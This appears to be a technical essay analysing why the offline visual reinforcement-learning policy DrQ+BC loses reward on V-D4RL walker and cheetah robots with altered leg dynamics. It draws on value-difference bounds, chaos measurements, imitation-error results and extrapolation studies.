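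Better training might likewise enlarge Offline DV2's gap in points without making it any worse on new bodies.

V-D4RL's random datasets give a rough floor for its scores. Lu and colleagues recorded average scores of 4.2 for random movement on the standard walker and 0.7 on the standard cheetah. Subtracting these from the DrQ+BC scores gives drops of 30% for the walker and 40% for the cheetah, almost the same as without the subtraction. Chance therefore explains very little of DrQ+BC's score, unless random movement scores much higher on A and H than on the standard bodies, which is possible but seems unlikely.

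A random policy is an easy floor to beat. Keshari suggests stricter ones, such as always taking the best single action or training a policy without observations. On a scale that uses the no-observation policy as its floor, four of the eight games scored close to zero, including two that were clearly above the random floor. For the cheetah, a policy trained without images might learn a fixed rhythm of leg movements that gives it some speed on any torso. If it reached 30 on A and H, Offline DV2's steady score would be much less impressive, and more of what DrQ+BC retained would have nothing to do with seeing the body. Nobody has reported that control for these robots.

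Keshari's experiments include a lower reference point for scores but no strong policy to provide an upper one, so they cannot show how difficult the test levels are. A study that reports only specialists has the opposite limitation.

### Two bodies, one average

Lu and colleagues report only the average score across A and H, the smallest and largest bodies. DrQ+BC's walker average of 65.1 could mean that it scored about 65 on both bodies or, at the extreme, 90.8 on one, with no drop, and 39.4 on the other. For the cheetah, the same extreme would be 71.6 on one body, with no drop, and 14.8 on the other.

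If a policy fails only on long legs, the cause might be their inertia, because the joints may lack the torque to swing them in time. Equal losses on short and long legs would suggest a cause common to both, such as differing from the legs in the training data.

Similar distances from the training range may not produce similar losses either. *Model-Based Transfer Learning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested how well a linear function of the distance between contexts predicts the generalisation gap. The correlation between predicted and observed gaps was between 0.3 and 0.5 for many tasks, but closer to 0 for HalfCheetah, another simulated two-legged runner.

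Averaging over episodes can also hide how a policy fails. V-D4RL episodes do not end when the robot falls, so a policy may spend most of an episode on the ground and still record a low score. As an invented example, a policy that scores 91 in 70% of its episodes and 5 in the rest averages about 65, the same as one that scores about 65 every time because it walks a little badly. The first policy occasionally falls over and needs a better recovery, while the second has a poor gait for that body.

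### Could the drop be noise?

There is little doubt that DrQ+BC's performance drops, although Lu and colleagues give error bars only for the unmodified bodies and not for the dynamics experiment. On the unmodified bodies, with medium-expert data, DrQ+BC's standard deviation across seeds was between 2.0 and 8.2 points, depending on the robot and the amount of data. Policies may vary more on unfamiliar bodies. But even if the standard deviation on A and H were 20 points, the standard error over six seeds would be about 8, and both of DrQ+BC's drops are more than three times that.

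The smaller differences are uncertain. The data cannot show whether DrQ+BC loses more than BC on the walker, or less than BC on the cheetah. The cheetah's 6.5-point loss on D and E is also uncertain, although BC's similar loss makes it a little more credible.

The six training seeds also don't measure how much the results depend on which gaits were recorded. According to the data release on Hugging Face, Lu and colleagues used a single seed for all data generation, so every training run on the altered bodies learned from the same recordings. Controllers can arrive at quite different gaits for the same body, and some gaits may carry over to longer legs better than others.

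The choice of test levels can also affect the result. Keshari compared two encoder designs by testing the same trained Heist policies on three random selections of test levels. The p-value for the difference in test score ranged from 0.028 to 0.27, so whether the difference looked statistically significant depended on the selection.

More recent studies of changed dynamics use larger samples. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) uses 20 contexts for training, 20 for testing inside the training range and 20 for testing outside it. It runs ten episodes in each context, repeats the training with ten seeds, and reports confidence intervals around the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the results. With 20 contexts outside the range, one unusually difficult body affects the result much less than it does with two.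 The study also scales returns between a minimum and a maximum, but it sets these per environment, not per context, so a context where high returns are impossible still counts against the policy.

### Has anyone repeated the experiment?

Lu and colleagues first posted their results in June 2022 and published the final version in 2023. Researchers have since used V-D4RL mostly for its other datasets. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* tested its algorithm on all the datasets with a single body and no visual distractions. *Behavior Preference Regression for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) followed it in leaving out the distractions, and reports results for the standard walking and running tasks. Chang (2024), in *Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning for Visual Distractions via Domain Adversarial Training*, used the distraction data and extended them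 to more robots, but changing an image's background does not change the physics.

No rerun of the A to H experiment appears to have been published, so the 28% and 40% drops still rest on one set of recordings and six training runs per robot. A rerun would not be especially demanding. The code is public, and according to the instructions on Hugging Face, training on the altered bodies requires only a change of data folder. Lu and colleagues trained DrQ+BC on 500,000 observations in 8 hours on one graphics processor. Reporting A and H separately would need no extra training, and a random floor would need only a few episodes of random movement on each body. Reference returns would take more work, because someone would have to train specialists on A and H.

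## Why does a fixed policy earn less when the dynamics change?

On a walker with longer legs, DrQ+BC uses the same policy it learned from the bodies in its training data. A mathematical argument gives a rough idea of how much reward the policy can lose as a result, and most of that argument applies to any fixed policy, however it was trained.

### A policy that pushes too hard

Here is an invented example in one dimension. A cart is at position x and should be at 0. At each step, the policy gives it a push u, and the dynamics are

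next x = x + b u

The number b is the context, as leg length is for the walker. It determines how far a push of a given size moves the cart. The policy is u = −x, which is ideal when b = 1 because it brings the cart to 0 in one step. For any other b, putting the policy into the dynamics gives

next x = (1 − b) x

so each step multiplies the cart's position by 1 − b. Suppose the reward at each step is −|x|, the discount factor γ is 0.99, and the cart starts at x = 1.

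| b | Multiplier, 1 − b | Position after five steps | Discounted return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.03 | −1.98 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1.00 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.03 | −1.98 |
| 1.9 | −0.9 | −0.59 | −9.17 |
| 2.5 | −1.5 | −7.59 | falls without limit |

At b = 0.5 the pushes are too weak, and at b = 1.5 they overshoot. In both cases the cart still ends up at 0, because the policy responds to each new position. Above b = 2, every push leaves the cart further from 0. The policy therefore loses little performance when the dynamics change moderately, but fails abruptly once b exceeds 2.

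A specialist for each b would use u = −x/b and earn −1 every time, so the whole loss here comes from a failure to generalise, not from harder dynamics. The direction of the change also matters, because weaker pushes never move the cart farther from 0, while strong enough pushes make it diverge. If the walker behaves similarly, its losses on A and H, the shortest and longest legs, could be very different.

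### Switching the physics one step at a time

For the general case, let V_old(s) be a policy's expected discounted return from state s under the old dynamics, and V_new(s) the same return under the new dynamics. V_old and V_new written without a state are averages over starting states. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Framework for Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantees*, derived an exact formula for the difference between the two returns to compare a learned model with the real environment. Zhang and colleagues used the same method to compare two environments from the same family.

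The method changes the dynamics one step at a time. Let Z_k be the expected return if the first k transitions follow the new rule and all later ones follow the old rule. For the walker, this means that its legs are long for k decisions and then return to their old length. Z_0 is V_old, and Z_k approaches V_new as k grows, so

V_new − V_old = (Z_1 − Z_0) + (Z_2 − Z_1) + (Z_3 − Z_2) + …

Two neighbouring terms, Z_k and Z_k+1, differ in a single transition. Up to that point the policy has met the same states and taken the same actions, and afterwards both follow the old rule. The difference is therefore the gap in old value between the two possible next states:

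Z_k+1 − Z_k = γ^(k+1) E[ V_old(s′ under T_new) − V_old(s′ under T_old) ]

The discount weights γ + γ² + γ³ + … add up to γ/(1 − γ), which gives

V_new − V_old = γ/(1 − γ) × E[ V_old(s′ under T_new) − V_old(s′ under T_old) ]

The expectation is now an average over the states and actions that occur when the policy runs under the new dynamics, with earlier ones weighted more heavily. For γ = 0.99, the factor is 0.99/0.01 = 99. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the return is at most 100, and an average loss of 0.1 in future value per step reduces it by 9.9.

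This equation is exact if the rewards and starting states are the same in both environments and the policy takes the same action in the same state. V-D4RL may not meet the last condition, because a longer leg changes the image, which could change the torque the policy chooses.

### From an equation to a bound

To limit the loss using only the difference between the dynamics, the derivation needs an assumption about smoothness. V_old is Lipschitz with constant L if its values at two states never differ by more than L times the distance between them. As *MOPO* (2020), a paper on offline learning with a world model, explains, the Wasserstein distance W is the largest gap in expected value that any function with L = 1 can have between two distributions. It follows that

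|V_new − V_old| ≤ γ/(1 − γ) × L × E[ W( T_new(s, a), T_old(s, a) ) ]

Replacing the average of W by its maximum over all states and actions gives a bound in terms of d, the distance between contexts defined earlier:

|V_new − V_old| ≤ γ/(1 − γ) × L × d(θ_new, θ_old)

Zhang and colleagues state this result, their Theorem 6, without L. Their last step is valid only if L is at most 1, which they do not mention. Luo and colleagues keep L, call the assumption behind it "strong" and note that not every real environment satisfies it. L cannot be left out in general, because the bound on the return would then depend on the choice of units. For example, measuring the walker's position in centimetres instead of metres makes the distances a hundred times larger and L a hundred times smaller.

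The bound limits how much one policy's return changes, not how far the policy falls behind a specialist. Lobel and Parr (2024) show in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* that a policy that was optimal under the old dynamics falls behind the new specialist by at most the change in its own return between the environments plus the change in the specialist's. Similar dynamics therefore limit both kinds of loss, provided the values are smooth. Zhang and colleagues bound the difference between the specialists' own returns with a larger factor, γ/(1 − γ)², which is 9,900 for γ = 0.99.

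### Why the bound cannot predict a score

The cart shows how loose the bound can be. At b = 1 its value function is −|x|, so L is exactly 1. With pushes no larger than 1, changing b to 1.5 moves the next position by at most 0.5. The bound on the loss is therefore 99 × 0.5 = 49.5, but the table shows a true loss of only 0.98.

The bound would equal the true loss if it used the average mismatch instead of the maximum. The maximum would be right if the cart received a full-strength push at every step, but the cart is soon close to 0 and needs only small pushes. Calculating the average for the walker requires the states that the policy visits on the walker's new legs, and anyone who can run the policy on those legs can measure its return directly.

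The bound is also the same whether a mismatch raises or lowers the return. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bound is useless once L × d exceeds about 1.01, because it then allows a loss of more than 100, the largest possible return.

Another approach avoids the smoothness assumption by comparing probabilities instead of distances. The classic result of this kind is the simulation lemma. It uses ε, the largest total difference in next-state probabilities, and bounds the loss by γε / 2(1 − γ)² when the rewards are unchanged. Lobel and Parr show that this overestimates how differences in probability accumulate, and they derive the tightest possible version:

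1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε/2))

For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.02, the classic bound allows a loss of 99 out of 100, and the tight bound allows about 50. Even the tight bound does not help with the walker, because its simulator is deterministic. If longer legs change the next state at all, the old and new next-state distributions do not overlap. ε then takes its maximum value of 2, and the tight bound allows a loss of 99, whether the legs grew by a millimetre or by half a metre.

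### Is the walker smooth enough?

Whether V_old is Lipschitz depends on how fast two nearly identical runs separate. The maximal Lyapunov exponent, λ, measures this rate, with a tiny initial difference growing roughly like e^(λt) after t steps. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) proves that, under mild conditions, the value function is Lipschitz if λ is below −ln γ, which is about 0.01 for γ = 0.99. Above that threshold, differences between runs grow faster than discounting shrinks them, and the guarantee no longer holds.

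Wang and colleagues give an example much like the cart, in which each step multiplies the position x by a constant but x cannot go beyond −1 or 1. Suppose the constant is 1.5 and the cost at each step is |x|. The total cost is 0 when x starts at exactly 0, but by their formula it is more than 70 out of a possible 100 when x starts a millionth away.

The walker and cheetah appear to be above the threshold too. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies online in the Control Suite and estimated their exponents. For policies trained with Dreamer V3, a successor to DreamerV2, λ was 0.16 for the walking walker and 0.03 for the running cheetah. At those rates, a small difference doubles about every 4 steps for the walker and every 21 for the cheetah. Policies trained with TD3, the algorithm that DrQ+BC's cloning term was designed for, were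 also chaotic on both robots. When the robots took no actions, λ was zero, so the policies created the instability.

In one demonstration, Young and Pugeault changed the walker's starting torso angle by 0.0005 degrees. The runs were clearly different after 50 steps, and their total rewards varied considerably. These results are a good reason not to trust the Lipschitz assumption for these robots, although nobody appears to have made the same measurements for DrQ+BC.

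A policy can still earn a high return when its motion is chaotic. The Dreamer V3 walker, for example, averaged 949 out of 1,000. Two runs can quickly diverge while the walker walks well in both. On longer legs, a policy will very likely leave its old trajectories within a few strides, but this lowers its reward only if it also stops walking properly.

### Two sources of loss

A fixed policy can earn a lower return because the best action in a familiar state has changed. On longer legs, the torque that used to produce a good stride may be too weak. The cart at b = 1.5 has only this problem. If the training data covered positions from −1 to 1, the cart stays in that range, but its pushes are 50% stronger than they should be.

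Small errors can also carry the policy into states that the data never covered. At b = 2.5, the cart goes from 1 to −1.5 in one step. The invented policy still pushes by −x there. But a neural network trained only on positions between −1 and 1 might output almost anything, and its errors would add to the overshoot.

Whether such errors grow depends on how strongly the system amplifies them. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) bounds a model's error over many steps using its one-step error and a Lipschitz constant for the transitions. The same reasoning works for two bodies under one policy. If each step adds a difference of at most Δ and multiplies the existing difference by at most K, the total after n steps is at most

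Δ (1 + K + K² + … + K^(n−1))

With K = 0.9, the total never exceeds 10Δ. With K = 1.1, it can pass 1,000Δ within 50 steps.

Research on imitation learning has studied compounding errors in more detail, though on unchanged dynamics. In Levine and colleagues' theorem, for example, mistakes grow with the square of the episode length H. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) calculates the loss for a policy that errs with probability ε at each step and never recovers from its first error. The policy's expected loss is at most about εH², or H if that is smaller. With ε = 0.001 and 500 decisions, it loses about 107 decisions on average, compared with 0.5 if it could recover immediately from each error. Doubling the episode to 1,000 decisions raises the loss without recovery to about 368. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) derives the equivalent for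 discounted returns, where the worst-case loss grows with 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 for γ = 0.99.

Quadratic growth is a worst case, and researchers disagree about how often anything like it happens. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that the loss grows at most linearly with H if the expert is deterministic, the same policy applies at every time step and training uses a logarithmic loss. When they cloned an expert on Walker2d, another simulated two-legged robot, the loss as a share of the available reward did not depend on episode length.

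*To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found a strong dependence on episode length in similar tasks, and suggests that the deeper cause is that the policy cannot represent the expert, not that there are too few samples. That could apply to V-D4RL, where the controllers that produced the data used joint readings but DrQ+BC receives only images.

The worst case is more severe when actions are continuous, as torques are. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with H for simple, smooth policies even in stable systems. If the dynamics may be unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can rule out such growth. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) derives growth of up to 2^H. In practice the effect can be much milder. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026)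 found that compounding errors had a significant effect on its results with 100 demonstrations, but were a secondary factor with moderate or large datasets.

Errors are probably more likely to compound in a new body. In the calculation above, the policy leaves familiar states only when it makes an occasional mistake. With longer legs, every torque has a slightly different effect than it had in the data, so the policy drifts from familiar states even if it reproduces the recorded actions perfectly.

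V-D4RL reports scores on A and H but not the postures that the policy went through, so it does not show how much each source contributed. Training a specialist on each extreme body and comparing its torques with DrQ+BC's could help answer this. Large differences in postures found in the data would suggest that the best actions had changed. If the torques differed mainly in postures absent from the data, compounding errors would be the likelier cause.

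### Why the middle can be safer than the ends

The cart example also suggests why a policy might work in contexts between its training contexts but not beyond them. Suppose the training data come from b = 0.5 and b = 1.5, and the policy is u = −kx, with the same k for both. Setting k = 1 works equally well for both, giving multipliers of 0.5 and −0.5. The multiplier, 1 − kb, is linear in b, so between the two training values its size never exceeds the larger of its sizes at the ends. A policy that works at both ends must therefore work everywhere in between.

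Outside the training range there is no such limit, but the policy still has some margin at the edge, since training stops at b = 1.5 and the cart diverges only above b = 2. How much a policy loses under extrapolation depends on both this margin and the size of the change.

This fits the scores of DrQ+BC's walker, which held steady on the intermediate bodies and fell on the extreme ones. But the guarantee for intermediate values depends on this example being one-dimensional. With several joints, a policy can be stable on two bodies and unstable on one between them. The cheetah's 9% loss on D and E, if real, would be a milder failure of interpolation.

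The cart would diverge at b = 2.5 under u = −x whether an engineer wrote that policy or a program learned it online or from recordings. To avoid this, the policy would have to estimate b from its observations and adjust its pushes. The value-difference equation does not depend on the training method either, and the online policies that Zhang and colleagues tested also did worse on new bodies. A drop under new dynamics is therefore not in itself evidence of a fault in offline learning. Offline training may still make the drop larger, because an online learner can practise recovering from its own mistakes, while an offline learner has only the recoveries in its data.

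## Can the policy tell which dynamics it is facing?

A policy can adjust to a new body only if its inputs differ between bodies, and Lu and colleagues hoped that camera images would provide that difference. They argued that a policy given only joint readings may have to infer a changed limb from how the robot moves, which requires more complicated methods.

The experiment is a weak test of this idea because it includes no policy trained on joint readings for comparison. DrQ+BC's steady score on walkers D and E fits the idea, but a single gait that suits every leg length in the range could also explain it. The camera showed the legs just as clearly on walkers A and H, but the score still fell by 28%.

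### Visible and hidden dynamics

In the cart example, a push of size u moves the cart by bu, and a policy that always pushes by −x diverges at b = 2.5. If the policy could observe b, it could push by −x/b and reach 0 in one step, for a return of −1.

If b is hidden, the policy can't infer it from the position x alone, but it can from the result of a push. Suppose the cart starts at 1, receives a push of −1 and lands at −1.5. Then b = (−1.5 − 1) / (−1) = 2.5, and the policy can choose the next push to bring the cart exactly to 0. The return is then −1 − 0.99 × 1.5, or about −2.5, whereas the fixed policy's return falls without limit.

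This calculation needs the push as well as the two positions. DrQ+BC's three images show a leg's acceleration but not the torque that caused it. A torque of 1 on one leg produces the same acceleration as a torque of 2 on a leg with twice the inertia.

Many changes in dynamics, including changes in friction and motor strength, are invisible in a still image. *Prototypical context-aware dynamics generalization for high-dimensional model-based reinforcement learning* (2022), for example, trains on images of the walker and cheetah while varying their limb mass and joint damping. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a policy can instead estimate the dynamics from a history of observations, and that this estimate can change within an episode. In *Physics-Informed Causal Reasoning for Nonstationary Robot Dynamics* (2026), a simulated robot's payload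 grew from 0.1 to 4 kg. A network condensed the robot's recent torques and movements into four numbers, which a dynamics model used to predict the robot's motion. New observations updated the estimate, but the method did not forecast further changes in the load.

Whether the dynamics are visible in the images affects what training can achieve. If leg length is visible, a single rule from images to torques can be right for every body, and the difficulty is applying that rule to unfamiliar images. If friction is hidden, the same three images may require different torques on different floors, so a policy without memory has to compromise, however much data it has.

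A policy that can't tell which dynamics it is facing can sometimes do well enough with one compromise behaviour. *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* (2023) trained CartPole policies online on poles of length 1, 4 and 6 and tested them on 301 lengths between 0.1 and 10. Policies that did not receive the pole length eventually generalised about as well as those that did. But they needed more than 600,000 training steps to pass an average reward of 400, while most of the others needed fewer than 100,000. The paper suggests that experience from the different poles interfered during training.

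### Why seeing a longer leg is not enough

To use leg length, DrQ+BC has to infer it from the image and then choose torques that suit it. Either step can fail when the leg length is outside the training range.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied networks made of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. They proved that if a very wide two-layer ReLU network is trained in very small steps, its output approaches a straight line along any direction away from the origin. Ordinary networks behaved similarly in their experiments, and straight lines fitted the predictions outside the training range with an R² above 0.99. The networks therefore failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. They could extrapolate linear functions, but only if the training data covered enough directions.

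The right push for the cart, −x/b, is not linear in b. Suppose a network has learned the factor 1/b perfectly for b between 0.5 and 1.5, and continues in a straight line above b = 1.5. At b = 2.5 it outputs 0.22 instead of 0.4, so the pushes are too weak, but the cart still settles at 0. At b = 3 the factor reaches zero and the cart gets no push, and above b = 3 the policy pushes the wrong way.

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, note that the theorem covers only ReLU networks, although they measured a similar divergence in a network with smoother units. They argue that a model generalises outside its training data only if its computation has the same structure as the process that produced the data. Control can often succeed without this exact match. For example, the factor at b = 2.5 is off by 44%, but the cart still reaches 0 because the policy keeps responding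 to the remaining error.

A policy given the true context would still face this difficulty. *Cross-Controller Transfer via In-Context Behavior Adaptation* (2026) considers robots whose low-level controllers have different settings. A policy that receives those settings as numbers still has to learn how an expert would act under them, which would require demonstrations of many combinations of tasks and settings.

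The image step has a different weakness. For *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) trained more than 2,000 models, using 17 approaches, to read properties such as size and position from images. In the extrapolation test, a model might train on small and medium objects and then estimate the size of large ones. The models usually predicted values within the training range, closer to the training average than the true values were. Their estimates of the other properties, whose values were familiar from training, stayed fairly accurate.

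If DrQ+BC's encoder behaves like this, the policy would respond to an unusually long leg as if it were a more ordinary one, but would still estimate the walker's posture fairly well. The consequences depend on the size of the error. If the cart's policy estimates b = 2.5 as 1.5, the cart overshoots but settles. If it estimates 1.2, the cart moves from 1 to −1.08 and gets further from 0 with each later step. The comparison with DrQ+BC is indirect, because Schott and colleagues trained their models explicitly to predict size, while DrQ+BC's encoder is trained only to help predict returns.

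An unfamiliar image might also weaken the policy's response to everything in it. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested image and text networks on eight datasets. As inputs became less like the training data, the outputs tended to approach a constant, often close to the best single answer one could give without seeing the input. They traced this to the later layers, where unfamiliar inputs produced smaller signals and the network's fixed bias terms largely determined the output. There were exceptions, including images designed to fool the network.

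If a cloned policy is trained on squared error, the constant output with the lowest error is the average recorded torque. A walker that constantly applied that torque would not walk, and one whose output drifted partway towards it would make weaker corrections. Nobody appears to have tested whether outputs drift this way on walkers A and H. Still, these image experiments are a closer comparison than the straight-line theorem, because a longer leg changes the pattern of pixels without making any pixel brighter than usual.

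A model may keep working somewhat beyond the range of its training data. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) trained image generators to draw circles of a requested size. A model trained on radii from 9 to 16 succeeded from 5 to 18, and one trained on 5 to 20 succeeded from 3 to 24. Well beyond the training sizes, the circles began to look square. The margin for inferring leg length could be quite different, but it would also depend on the training range.

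One way to check the encoder is to fit a simple readout that predicts leg length from its features. The test would have to include A and H. *Beyond the Training Cameras* (2026) found that learned features and a few basic image measurements predicted viewing direction equally well at familiar camera positions, and differed only at positions outside that range.

### Changing the picture but not the physics

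V-D4RL includes an experiment in which only the images change. Lu and colleagues rendered recorded behaviour with visual distractions, such as different backgrounds and colours, at three levels of severity. They added recordings that shared one fixed distraction to the original data, then tested the policies on unseen distractions of the same severity. DrQ+BC learned from medium-expert cheetah data and Offline DV2 from random walker data, because each method does well on the kind of data it was given.

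The table gives some of their scores out of 100. In the 0% rows, the training data contain no distractions, so both kinds are new to the policy.

| Method and robot | Severity | Share of data with the distraction | Original images | Training distraction | Unseen distractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ+BC, cheetah | low | 0% | 79.1 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| DrQ+BC, cheetah | low | 25% | 73.9 | 77.5 | 8.7 |
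| DrQ+BC, cheetah | low | 100% | 4.2 | 86.6 | 4.5 |
| DrQ+BC, cheetah | high | 25% | 76.7 | 76.8 | 1.3 |
| Offline DV2, walker | low | 0% | 28.7 | 25.9 | 20.0 |
| Offline DV2, walker | low | 25% | 28.1 | 22.0 | 14.0 |
| Offline DV2, walker | low | 100% | 29.4 | 29.7 | 18.6 |
| Offline DV2, walker | high | 25% | 24.6 | 10.1 | 6.4 |

When 25% of its training data had low-severity distractions, DrQ+BC scored 89% lower with an unseen distraction than with a familiar one. When it trained only on distracted images, it failed on the original images because they were too unfamiliar, even without distractions.

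Offline DV2 lost 36% in the same 25% condition. At high severity, its score on unseen distractions was 6.4, not far above the 4.2 that random movement earns. Offline DV2 was clearly less brittle than the other method at low severity, but the two methods used different robots and data, so the world model may not be the only reason.

Lu and colleagues looked for an explanation in Offline DV2's decoder, the part of the world model that turns its internal state back into an image. The policy does not use the decoder, but the decoded images give some idea of what the internal state contains. The researchers trained models on one distraction, ran them under another and decoded the internal states. The images had the wrong surroundings but often showed the walker in the right pose. A model trained on two distractions did worse. Its reconstruction switched robot colour and background partway through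 an episode, and the pose became confused.

These pictures make it plausible that the internal state still encodes the positions of the joints when the background changes. But they are selected examples with no measurement of pose error, and DrQ+BC has no decoder, so it can't be tested the same way. Lu and colleagues did not report reconstructions of the altered bodies. Decoding the internal state for walker H would show whether the reconstructed legs have their true length or the shorter length seen in training.

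The distraction results show that unfamiliar images alone can severely degrade a DrQ+BC policy, so some of its loss on A and H could come from the legs' appearance, but they do not show how much. DrQ+BC kept 60% of its training score on the extreme cheetahs and only 11% on the unseen distractions, so the two visual changes are not equivalent. The policy should ignore a new background even if it alters much of the picture, but it may need to respond to a longer leg, which alters only a small part. Making the encoder ignore more of the image could help with distractions while removing information that the policy needs about its body.

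Two simulator tests, neither of which V-D4RL includes, could separate the two causes. One would draw longer legs on a walker that still moves like a familiar one, and a large drop in performance would point to the encoder's response to appearance. The other would draw familiar legs but give the walker the dynamics of longer ones, so a large drop would point to the physics.

### Averaging over hidden dynamics

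In *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when one model learns from several hidden dynamics. They used forward-backward (FB) representations, which learn many policies from reward-free recordings so a user can choose the task later.

The method estimates M(s, a, s⁺), the expected discounted number of future visits to state s⁺ after action a in state s. Once a reward is known, the value of an action follows:

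Q(s, a) = sum over s⁺ of r(s⁺) M(s, a, s⁺)

FB approximates M using the dot product of a forward vector F(s, a, z) and a backward vector B(s⁺), where z is a list of numbers that identifies a policy. At test time, it averages r(s)B(s) over recorded states to find z for the new task, then picks the action with the largest F(s, a, z) · z.

Problems arise when the same state leads to different futures in different environments. Suppose a goal lies behind a wall, with an open door on the left in one layout and on the right in another. The agent knows its coordinates but not the layout. In the first layout, going left leads to 8 discounted visits to the goal and going right leads to none. In the second, the numbers are reversed. A model trained equally on both layouts estimates 4 visits for either direction, so its estimates don't favor the open door, even in a layout from its training data. Bobrin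 and colleagues call this interference.

They also derive a bound on the resulting loss:

loss ≤ 3R / (1 − γ) × (ε_k + Δ)

R is the largest reward, ε_k is the smallest worst-case error that FB can achieve across k environments, and Δ is the error from limited data and imperfect training. Adding an environment can never reduce ε_k, but it may reduce Δ by adding data. The bound therefore does not determine whether more environments make the policy worse.

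Belief-FB addresses this by adding a transformer that condenses a set of transitions (s, a, s′) into a vector h describing the dynamics. The transformer learns by helping to predict next states. F then takes h as an extra input, so the model can predict different futures for the two layouts. A further version, Rotation-FB, also chooses each z close to the h of its environment during training, so that policies for different dynamics occupy different parts of the space.

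Two of the test environments were mazes with new layouts, one a grid of four rooms and the other a continuous maze for a moving point. On unseen four-room layouts, Rotation-FB scored 0.61, Belief-FB 0.40 and plain FB 0.15. The same random procedure generated these layouts and the training ones, so they were new but within the training range.

The other two environments are closer to the V-D4RL problem. In Ant-Wind, a simulated four-legged robot walks in wind that came from three quarters of the circle in training and from the remaining quarter in testing. In Scene, a task from the OGBench suite, friction ranged from 0.4 to 1.0 in training and from 0.1 to 0.3 in testing.

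| Method | Ant-Wind, training | Ant-Wind, test | Scene, training | Scene, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB | 390 | 250 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| HILP | 410 | 410 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Contextual-FB | 450 | 350 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Oracle-ID | 780 | 50 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Belief-FB | 680 | 550 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Rotation-FB | 740 | 640 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

HILP learns features in which the distance between two states reflects the number of steps between them. Contextual-FB adjusts the reward using classifiers that detect changed dynamics. Oracle-ID receives a label for each training environment. Another baseline, which builds features from the graph of recorded transitions, scored 290 and 0.10 on the two tests.

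Bobrin and colleagues report zero-shot returns up to twice those of the baselines. In the two tests in the table, Rotation-FB beat the best baseline by less than that, 56% for wind and 38% for friction. It still fell below its training score, by 14% for wind and 21% for friction.

The friction test is stronger evidence about extrapolation than the wind test, because friction of 0.1 to 0.3 lies outside the training range by any definition. Wind directions form a circle, so the missing quarter has training winds on both sides. Winds in that quarter also combine a sideways and a forward component that each appear in the training data, which makes the wind test closer to what Kirk and colleagues call combinatorial interpolation.

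Oracle-ID's collapse shows that a policy needs more than perfect identification of the training environments. Its labels are arbitrary, so the policy has learned nothing about what a new environment's label means. A vector inferred from movement can place a new floor near similar ones.

These results do not transfer directly to DrQ+BC. The tasks do not use camera images, and Belief-FB, unlike DrQ+BC, receives a trajectory of random exploration from each test environment before it acts. In the maze experiments, performance was poor when this trajectory was shorter than an episode. Bobrin and colleagues acknowledge that random exploration may fail in more complex environments. The walker could be one of them, since it spends most of its time in failed positions when it moves randomly and may reveal little about how its legs behave in a stride.

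DrQ+BC's walker, which scored 90.8 across its four training bodies, also shows little sign of severe interference. Seeing the legs may have helped it tell the bodies apart. Interference would be more likely if the bodies differed only in friction or motor strength.

### Training a policy to adapt

Belief-FB infers the dynamics from exploration that someone else has arranged. In *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue that offline training should prepare a policy to gather this information itself. They call such a policy an adaptive policy prior. It needs memory of what has happened since deployment, enough flexibility to explore uncertain actions, and the ability to correct itself when those actions fail.

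Their reasoning is Bayesian. A limited dataset D is consistent with many possible environments M, so training should maximise the average return over them, weighted by their probability given D. After deployment, the history h changes those probabilities:

Pr(M | D, h) ∝ Pr(M | D) × Pr(h | M, D)

Suppose a walker's data imply an 80% chance that the floor is normal and a 20% chance that it is slippery. Then its foot slips, which happens 5% of the time on a normal floor and 90% of the time on a slippery one. Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 for the normal floor and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for the slippery one, so the chance that the floor is slippery rises to 0.18 / 0.22 ≈ 82%. The policy should now choose shorter steps, even if the walker's posture is the same as before the slip.

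A walker that stands still learns nothing about the floor. Briefly pushing with one foot may lose some reward, but this exploration is worthwhile if the information is likely to gain more reward in later steps than the push loses. A policy does not need to calculate these probabilities explicitly. It can learn to respond to its history by training across many plausible environments.

The formula doesn't fit the V-D4RL problem as written, because it assumes that the recordings and the new experience come from the same environment, even though Ni and colleagues list changed conditions as one reason for adaptation. Under that assumption, recordings of walkers with other leg lengths would rule out walker H, because H moves differently. To fit the problem, the model would have to treat leg length as a context that varies between episodes and give some probability to lengths outside the data. If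 it gave probability only to lengths between B and G, no amount of experience on H would lead it to the correct length.

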